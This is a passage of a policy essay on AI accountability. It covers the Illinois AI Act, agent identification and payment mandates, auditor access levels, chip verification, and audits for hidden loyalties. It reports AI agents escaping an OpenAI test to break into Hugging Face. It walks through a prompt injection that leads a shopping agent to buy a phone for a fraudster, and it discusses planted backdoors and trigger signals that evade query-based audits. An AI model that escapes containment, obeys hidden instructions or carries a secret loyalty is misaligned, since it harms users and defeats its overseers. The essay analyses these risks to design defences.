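The test has three criteria. *Coverage* concerns what ensures that developers consult everyone affected, and which kinds of infrastructure a proposal includes. *Integration* concerns how early and how closely people are involved, and whether communities can share what they learn with one another. *Outlook* is whether people can propose uses of AI that they want, as well as object to ones they don't.

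Unusually, the paper applies the test to its own team's earlier work, a 2019 accountability framework for AI in critical areas such as health and employment. The framework addressed the familiar problem of a hospital and a developer blaming each other for a harmful mistake. Each would file a document accepting particular responsibilities. The developer's would cover technical matters, such as the system's intended uses and how it was tested, and a qualified third party would have to approve it, much as an examiner approves a patent. In its own document, the hospital would then explain how it would inform patients and handle their appeals.

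The framework does only moderately well. It fills some regulatory and legal gaps and would give clearer duties to the two companies that blamed each other, but the developer and the hospital decide which communities count as affected, so they can leave out awkward ones. It does worse on integration, because patients can audit or challenge a decision once the system is running but have no part in building it and can't ask whether the hospital should use AI at all. It fails on outlook, because it involves people only to monitor and to approve or reject.

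The Illinois Act does worse than the 2019 framework. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. In principle, nearly everyone is subject to these risks, but the Act doesn't require anyone to consult the people at risk. An error like Robodebt would fall outside the Act because its damage was spread over hundreds of thousands of separate decisions.

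On integration, the Act involves members of the public only after something has gone wrong. Developers must give people a way to contact them but have no duty to answer. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state, but must explain why it qualifies, which few people outside a developer could do. Officials "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. This difference has some justification, because AI makes it easy to flood an agency with plausible complaints. Still, the agency could be required to read a sample of the public's reports and publish how many it had pursued. On outlook, the Act offers nothing, because its whole purpose is to prevent disasters.

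How much this counts against the Act depends on what one expects of it. Public meetings would probably contribute little to a rule about nerve agents, and voters elected the legislature that passed the Act. The test seems much better suited to a welfare program or a hospital's diagnostic software, where claimants and patients know things that the developer doesn't. The test also gives no guidance on what to do when affected people disagree. For example, tenants with clean records might like a screening program that tenants with an old eviction hate. And nobody has shown that systems built this way do less harm. A trial could compare the number of wrongful decisions at welfare offices that design their software with claimants and at offices that don't.

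### Courses, networks and paid objectors

Taking part is hard work, and it falls mostly on people with little time or money. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid therefore wanted free educational resources to give communities at least a basic understanding of AI. They also wanted a network for advocacy groups to help one another with consultations, and a public record of past problems so that each group wouldn't have to start from nothing.

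Finland offers a model for the first. In 2018, the University of Helsinki and a technology company launched a free online course called Elements of AI, which has attracted more than a million people worldwide. Enrolment figures don't show whether anyone who took the course later spotted a bad decision or got one changed. Including appeal instructions with every automated refusal might achieve more for less money.

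The best precedent for funding community groups may be California's regulation of electricity and telephone companies. Groups that make a substantial contribution to a case before the state's utilities commission can have their costs repaid by the utilities. Similarly, a tenants' association could hire a statistician to examine a tenant-screening program and have the vendor repay the cost. The regulator would have to decide which contributions were substantial, so it could favor polite critics over rude ones. Requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing groups to appeal would reduce this risk.

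### Costs, capture and repeal

An audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. At an assumed price of $2 million, it would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.002 per cent at one that earns $100 billion. Illinois avoids the worst of this disparity by exempting smaller companies from audits. But customers may still insist on audited suppliers, which could favour large firms, as Europe's privacy law did. Desai argues that assurance has to be practical for small developers too. A cheaper standard audit for narrow products would help, provided it did not become everyone's default.

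Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee. In Illinois a few developers will pay for the agency's work. They can't legally withhold the money, so this is safer than relying on donations, but the agency will still depend on them for much of its information. It's harder to tell whether companies shaped the bill to suit themselves. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports amendments that answered concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the agency itself. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and what an audit should contain, which may have improved the law. Lawmakers also delayed the start and ruled out private suits, which helped developers, though the article doesn't attribute those changes to any company.

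Developers can abandon voluntary promises when they no longer suit them. Illinois law partly addresses this by allowing fines for large developers that break their own published frameworks. But a developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under pressure from a competitor, it could drop an expensive safeguard and wait weeks to disclose and justify the change. Requiring notice before the change would give employees, customers and officials a chance to object.

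The hardest objection to answer is that people in power can remove the checks on them, and Hadshar concedes that officials might do so once safeguards become inconvenient. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it on his first day in office. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* now lists the order as defunct. A statute is harder to undo than an order because a majority of legislators must publicly vote to repeal it. Passing similar rules in several states adds protection, since no governor can repeal another state's law.

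That protection is vulnerable to federal action. Congress could override all the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois has also barred its own cities from regulating frontier models. If the state laws fell, a developer that sells in Europe would still have to report serious incidents to EU regulators, but those regulators can't help an American whose benefits an American agency has wrongly stopped.

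## Proposed technical systems: identification, access for auditors and verification

Laws on audits, incident reports and compensation assume that people outside a company can tell which AI system caused a harm and who was responsible for it. Often they can't. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages or buying goods) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations met, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Owns This Agent?*

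Engineers have proposed several systems that would give outsiders this kind of information. Each would also give new power to the people who use it. Someone who can identify an AI agent can also track what its owner does, and remote access for inspecting a chip may also make it possible to disable the chip.

### One bad purchase

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building safeguards around agents as well as into them. They compare this with traffic safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. Their infrastructure would link an agent's actions to a responsible person, shape its dealings with others, and detect and reverse harm.

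Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her bank details and asks it to buy running shoes for up to $150. A fraudster has hidden an instruction for AI agents on a page of shoe reviews. Her agent follows it, orders a $900 phone from an honest shop and has it sent to the fraudster.

Without special infrastructure, the shop sees an ordinary order with valid payment details. The company that hosts the agent's model has a record of the session but no reason to look at it. The woman will probably lose her money. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, American law presumes that she authorised the transfer because she gave the agent her details, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She would have a better chance of getting her money back if she had paid by credit card, because she could dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but the shop would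 then usually bear the loss.

A signed instruction could stop an AI agent from making a purchase the customer didn't authorize. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a digital "mandate" that says what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Once the agent has chosen, a second version of the mandate fixes the exact items and price. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, explains that shops and card issuers can check these records themselves and would notice any tampering. If the customer authorized shoes under $150 and the agent tried to buy a $900 phone, the order wouldn't match the mandate and the payment would fail.

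The check depends on a specific instruction. If the woman had authorised "anything I need for the new flat, up to $1,000", the phone would have passed. The shop could then use an identifier to see which agent placed the order and ask a trusted intermediary who is responsible for that agent. A log would show the hidden instruction, so she could prove that someone had hijacked the agent and that she hadn't just changed her mind. A way to undo the payment would return her $900, but if the phone had already left the shop, someone else would bear the loss.

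Chan and colleagues worry that easy refunds would make developers and customers careless, and suggest that people who want this protection pay a premium or cover part of each loss. They also propose "oversight layers", which hold an unusual action until a person approves it. These work badly if the person gets too many requests to read and approves them all anyway.

Agents could also carry certificates, for example to show that they delete sensitive data, but similar certificates for websites have a discouraging record. The company TRUSTe claimed to verify sites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and one study found that sites with its privacy seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

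### Standards under construction

The card networks are furthest ahead. Goodwin reports that Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify customers' instructions and keep records. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) began work on common standards for how agents prove whom they act for, starting from designs by Google and Mastercard. EMVCo, the card networks' technical body, is designing a service that would let banks and shops look up what a customer authorised. Companies have a commercial reason to hurry, because many consumers don't yet trust agents with payments. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), only 37 per cent would let an agent authorise payments, compared with 56 per cent who would let one search for products.

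The American government is at an earlier stage. Its standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, which drew over 600 formal responses according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who was behind an agent. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons notes that there is also no guidance on who is liable when an agent pays the wrong shop.

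Logs also lack a common format, so an auditor who examines agents from several companies has to interpret each company's records separately. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record that lets an auditor check a claim against its source. An auditor could use the record to confirm that an agent quoted a patient's blood test correctly, but not that the diagnosis was right.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. It relies on most capable agents sending what they read to a model on a company's servers. In the example, the shop could report the order to an authorised body such as the police, who would have the shop put a made-up reference code in a message to the agent. The police would then give the code and a narrow time window to the model companies, which would search their logs for the code to find the account. If the operator rewrites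 incoming text to remove such codes, the police can instead use an unusual combination of subject and tone that the agent needs to do its job.

In tests on real agents, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to hide. The method fails if the agent has stopped reading messages, if the model company is dishonest, or if the agent runs on its owner's own hardware. The last case is a serious gap, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model.

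### What an examiner can see

Once the responsible company is known, an examiner still has to find out what its system does and why. Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model an examiner can inspect, and treat access to the company's records separately.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | How the system answers the questions put to it | Whether it has a rare or hidden fault |
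| Some internal signals ("grey box") | Some lies and falsified answers | What the developer intended |
| All weights and internal activity ("white box") | Sometimes, a hidden aim | What people knew and did |
| Records of training and use | Who changed what, and who was told | Anything missing from the records |

Labels for levels of access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey box" for the access of a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs but not the weights. It also notes that an outside regulator can typically only query the model at first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that deeper access is rare and depends on the developer's discretion.

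Auditors can learn much about a system's common faults by querying it. If a fault affects a fraction p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no fault can therefore be fairly confident that any fault affects fewer than one case in 1,000. A fault just below that rate could still cause almost 10,000 wrong decisions in a benefits system that handles ten million claims.

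*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least this level of access, because it reveals no trade secrets and the same test works on different systems. The paper treats an audit as a statistical test that, like a trial, starts from a presumption. If a hiring tool is presumed fair, as British courts presumed that Horizon worked, the auditor must find strong evidence of bias, whereas if it is presumed unfair, the developer must provide evidence of fairness.

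Deeper access helps with some questions much more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. For measuring a gap between two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of internal access helped a lot and further levels added little.

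These results suggest that a city regulating hiring software should insist on more data before it disputes trade secret claims. The results are preliminary because the models in the first task were tiny and had only five inputs. An auditor with a better method might also need less access than these networks did.

Actual investigations have involved far less access than such experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

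Records matter most when people are at fault. Auditors could not have discovered by querying Robodebt's software that officials had withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, and they could not discover similar concealment by inspecting a modern model's weights.

### Researchers without an invitation

Journalists and academics often test systems without the owner's consent, and companies can make this risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but this doesn't clearly cover tests for racial bias, and it can't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting dangerous faults privately first. The EU's Digital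 Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but it doesn't cover systems used in hiring or welfare.

Better technology could reduce the conflict between auditors' access and developers' secrecy. A developer could load its model into a sealed area of a processor, the auditor could load secret test questions, and only the score would come out. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. A lender could prove that it used the same model for every applicant while keeping that model secret. In 2024, one such system took up to 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for checking every decision but might be fast enough for checking a random sample.

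Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn. A score from a sealed test shows that something went wrong, but an auditor who can't read the answers will have trouble explaining the failure to a victim or a judge. According to Chan and colleagues, how to analyse an agent's logs without exposing private information is an open problem.

### Counting chips

An audit is of little use if a developer shows the auditor one model and uses another. Chips might help detect this, because they are much harder to hide than software and large models need many of them. Most proposals come from people who want to verify international agreements on AI, but a legislature could use the same methods to check a company.

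A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it can be at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, because a customer can rent it from another continent. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

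*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and lets inspectors check it, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 72 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is enough for about 10²⁶ operations, roughly the threshold at which the Illinois law applies. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of the chip-hours each month, a secret training run of this size would take about four years using the rest.

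The weakness is that small amounts of unverified computing add up. Fifty such data centres could each hide 2 per cent of their computing and together finish the training run in a month, though splitting the work across so many sites would be difficult. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so an unverified share that is acceptable this year may be too large in three years.

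Signed attestations would make the register harder to falsify. The chip itself would sign a statement of which software it had loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which the operator declares whether a job is training a model or running one, and where in memory the model and data will be. The system then checks the declaration. A tampered chip could still send data without logging it, and a tampered processor could send unrecorded instructions to an intact chip.

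Parts of the proposed verification system already work. Recent AI chips can sign statements about their own configuration, and cloud companies sell services that depend on this. But in October 2025 researchers extracted the signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. They needed physical access, which a data centre's owner always has. Designers have proposed enclosures that destroy the chip if someone opens them, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the complete system in a large working data centre.

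Forecasts of a takeover by a company depend partly on how much computing a developer devotes to models that no official has seen, and even imperfect records would help establish this. The records would be useless against a harm like Robodebt, because an ordinary laptop could have done the calculations.

### Models that refuse, and models with a secret master

Another proposal is to train AI models to refuse clearly unlawful orders. This responds to the concern that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped coups. Developers have started trying something similar. Anthropic, for example, instructs its Claude models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

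A test can measure how often a model refuses in invented scenarios. Its behavior is harder to predict in a real one, where a user could give it a forged court order or divide the task into steps that each look harmless. Anyone who holds a model's weights, including an army that owns its model, can also retrain it to stop refusing.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one order in 100,000 is unlawful, and the model refuses every unlawful order but also one lawful order in 1,000. It will then refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Commanders would reasonably demand an override, and a would-be dictator would use it too. Automatically sending each refusal to an independent lawyer for review would be more useful than showing it only to the commander.

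Someone also has to decide what the model should treat as unlawful. If the developer decides, a private company gains a veto over a government, which is close to what the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. If the government decides, the model will follow whatever legal opinion the government supplies.

Audits for hidden loyalties check whether a model secretly serves one person or group. Querying the model is a weak test, because it may behave perfectly until it receives a particular signal. If the signal were six words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, and an auditor trying a billion per second would need about 32 million years to test them all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such backdoors.

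Auditors with deeper access to a model are more likely to find what is hidden in it. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. But teams in an exercise know there is something to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. Cryptographers have proved that, if digital signatures are secure, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical set of queries will reveal.

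Preventing tampering is therefore probably more promising than searching for it afterwards. A developer could require two people to approve each change to the training data and code, keep a permanent record of the changes and let outsiders inspect that record. These rules would make it much harder for a single employee to plant a secret loyalty. They would be less effective against a chief executive who can order both people to approve a change.

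### Who watches through the system

The common objection to these systems is that they can also be used to watch people. Payment records show that someone bought a train ticket, but an AI agent's log may also show that she asked how to leave her husband, compared lawyers and looked for a flat in another city. A government could demand that whoever holds the logs hand over a list of people who had contacted a union. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing.

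Tracing agents on request avoids constant identification, but the requests could be abused. A ministry that suspected a leak could put a different invented phrase in each copy of a document, then ask model companies to identify the owner of any agent that had read one of the phrases. That might lead it to a journalist. Chocron and colleagues assume that requests come from an authorised body with a legitimate reason, and that the model company keeps a record for audit. Under their proposal, the company also keeps each request secret from the account's owner. Secrecy makes sense during an investigation, but if it never ends, an innocent owner has no way to complain.

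Identification also creates a chokepoint, because if banks and shops deal only with registered agents, whoever controls the register can cut someone off from everyday transactions. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests. A federal court later ruled that using those powers was unreasonable, but by then the accounts had long been reopened.

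Leaving the matter alone would have costs too. Large platforms can already demand their own logins, and Chan and colleagues expect identification of agents to grow naturally out of accounts like Google's. Without a public standard, a few companies might therefore hold the same information under rules they write themselves. The designs differ a good deal in how much power they hand over:

| Design | Who runs it | Who can read the data | Who can cut someone off |
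|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agent companies | A card network | The network, and banks in part | The network |
| Signed mandates | Banks, shops and agent companies, under a shared standard | Each sees the part it needs | The customer; the bank can also decline a payment |
| Tracing on request | Model companies and an authorised body | The model company; the body learns which account matched | The model company |
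| Chips that report to their maker | The chip maker | The maker, and probably its government | The maker, if the chip has a remote off switch |
| Registers that inspectors check on site | The data centre's owner | Inspectors, ideally from several institutions | A court or regulator, acting openly |

Signed mandates look best for everyday purchases. Kaushik describes selective disclosure, which could let a shop see that the customer authorised the sale without seeing her whole budget. The customer could also keep her own copy, which nobody could alter without being detected. Similar records of wages would have helped Robodebt's victims. Letting people keep their own records also eases a conflict over how long companies should store logs. Companies that delete logs after a few months have less to hand over to a government, but they also destroy evidence of harms that take years to emerge.

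For names and other sensitive details, the holder could encrypt the data and split the key among five institutions, so that any three of them could unlock it together, but no fewer. The encryption would then enforce the rule requiring several signatures, and a minister couldn't waive it, though the safeguard would still fail if the minister appointed the heads of three of the institutions.

Large companies are helping to write the standards. At its launch, the FIDO Alliance's group on agents had chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its group on payments had chairs from Mastercard and Visa. These companies have the expertise, and a shared standard is better for small firms than several incompatible ones. But Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could refuse to recognise its competitors' identifiers, much as a restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google. Mistakes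 would also be hard to undo once everyone depended on the system. For example, the internet's method for directing traffic between networks still relies on unverified claims. In 2008 a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a safer version of the method.

For chips, the most important choice is whether to include a remote off switch, which isn't needed to check a chip's location or a register. A switch would let one company, or the government that can command it, disable hospitals and power companies abroad. Buyers are aware of this risk. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied existed. In 1993 the American government proposed a chip for encrypted telephones that would have let officials listen in with a warrant. A researcher soon found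 a way around the official access, few people bought the phones, and the government gave up. Countries that distrust monitored chips will also try to buy or build others, and inspectors will then see less than before.

The objection is strongest where monitoring would miss its intended targets and cover everyone else. A criminal gang or an intelligence service can run an open model on its own machines, where no company logs its use, while ordinary customers leave records with every request. Checks at the point of action avoid some of this, because a bank can refuse a large transfer that lacks a valid mandate wherever the agent runs. Governments can also focus monitoring on the organisations able to do harm on the scale of Robodebt or to train a frontier model. These organisations are few and already keep extensive records, so a law could require detailed logs from a welfare department or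 an AI developer and almost nothing from someone buying shoes.
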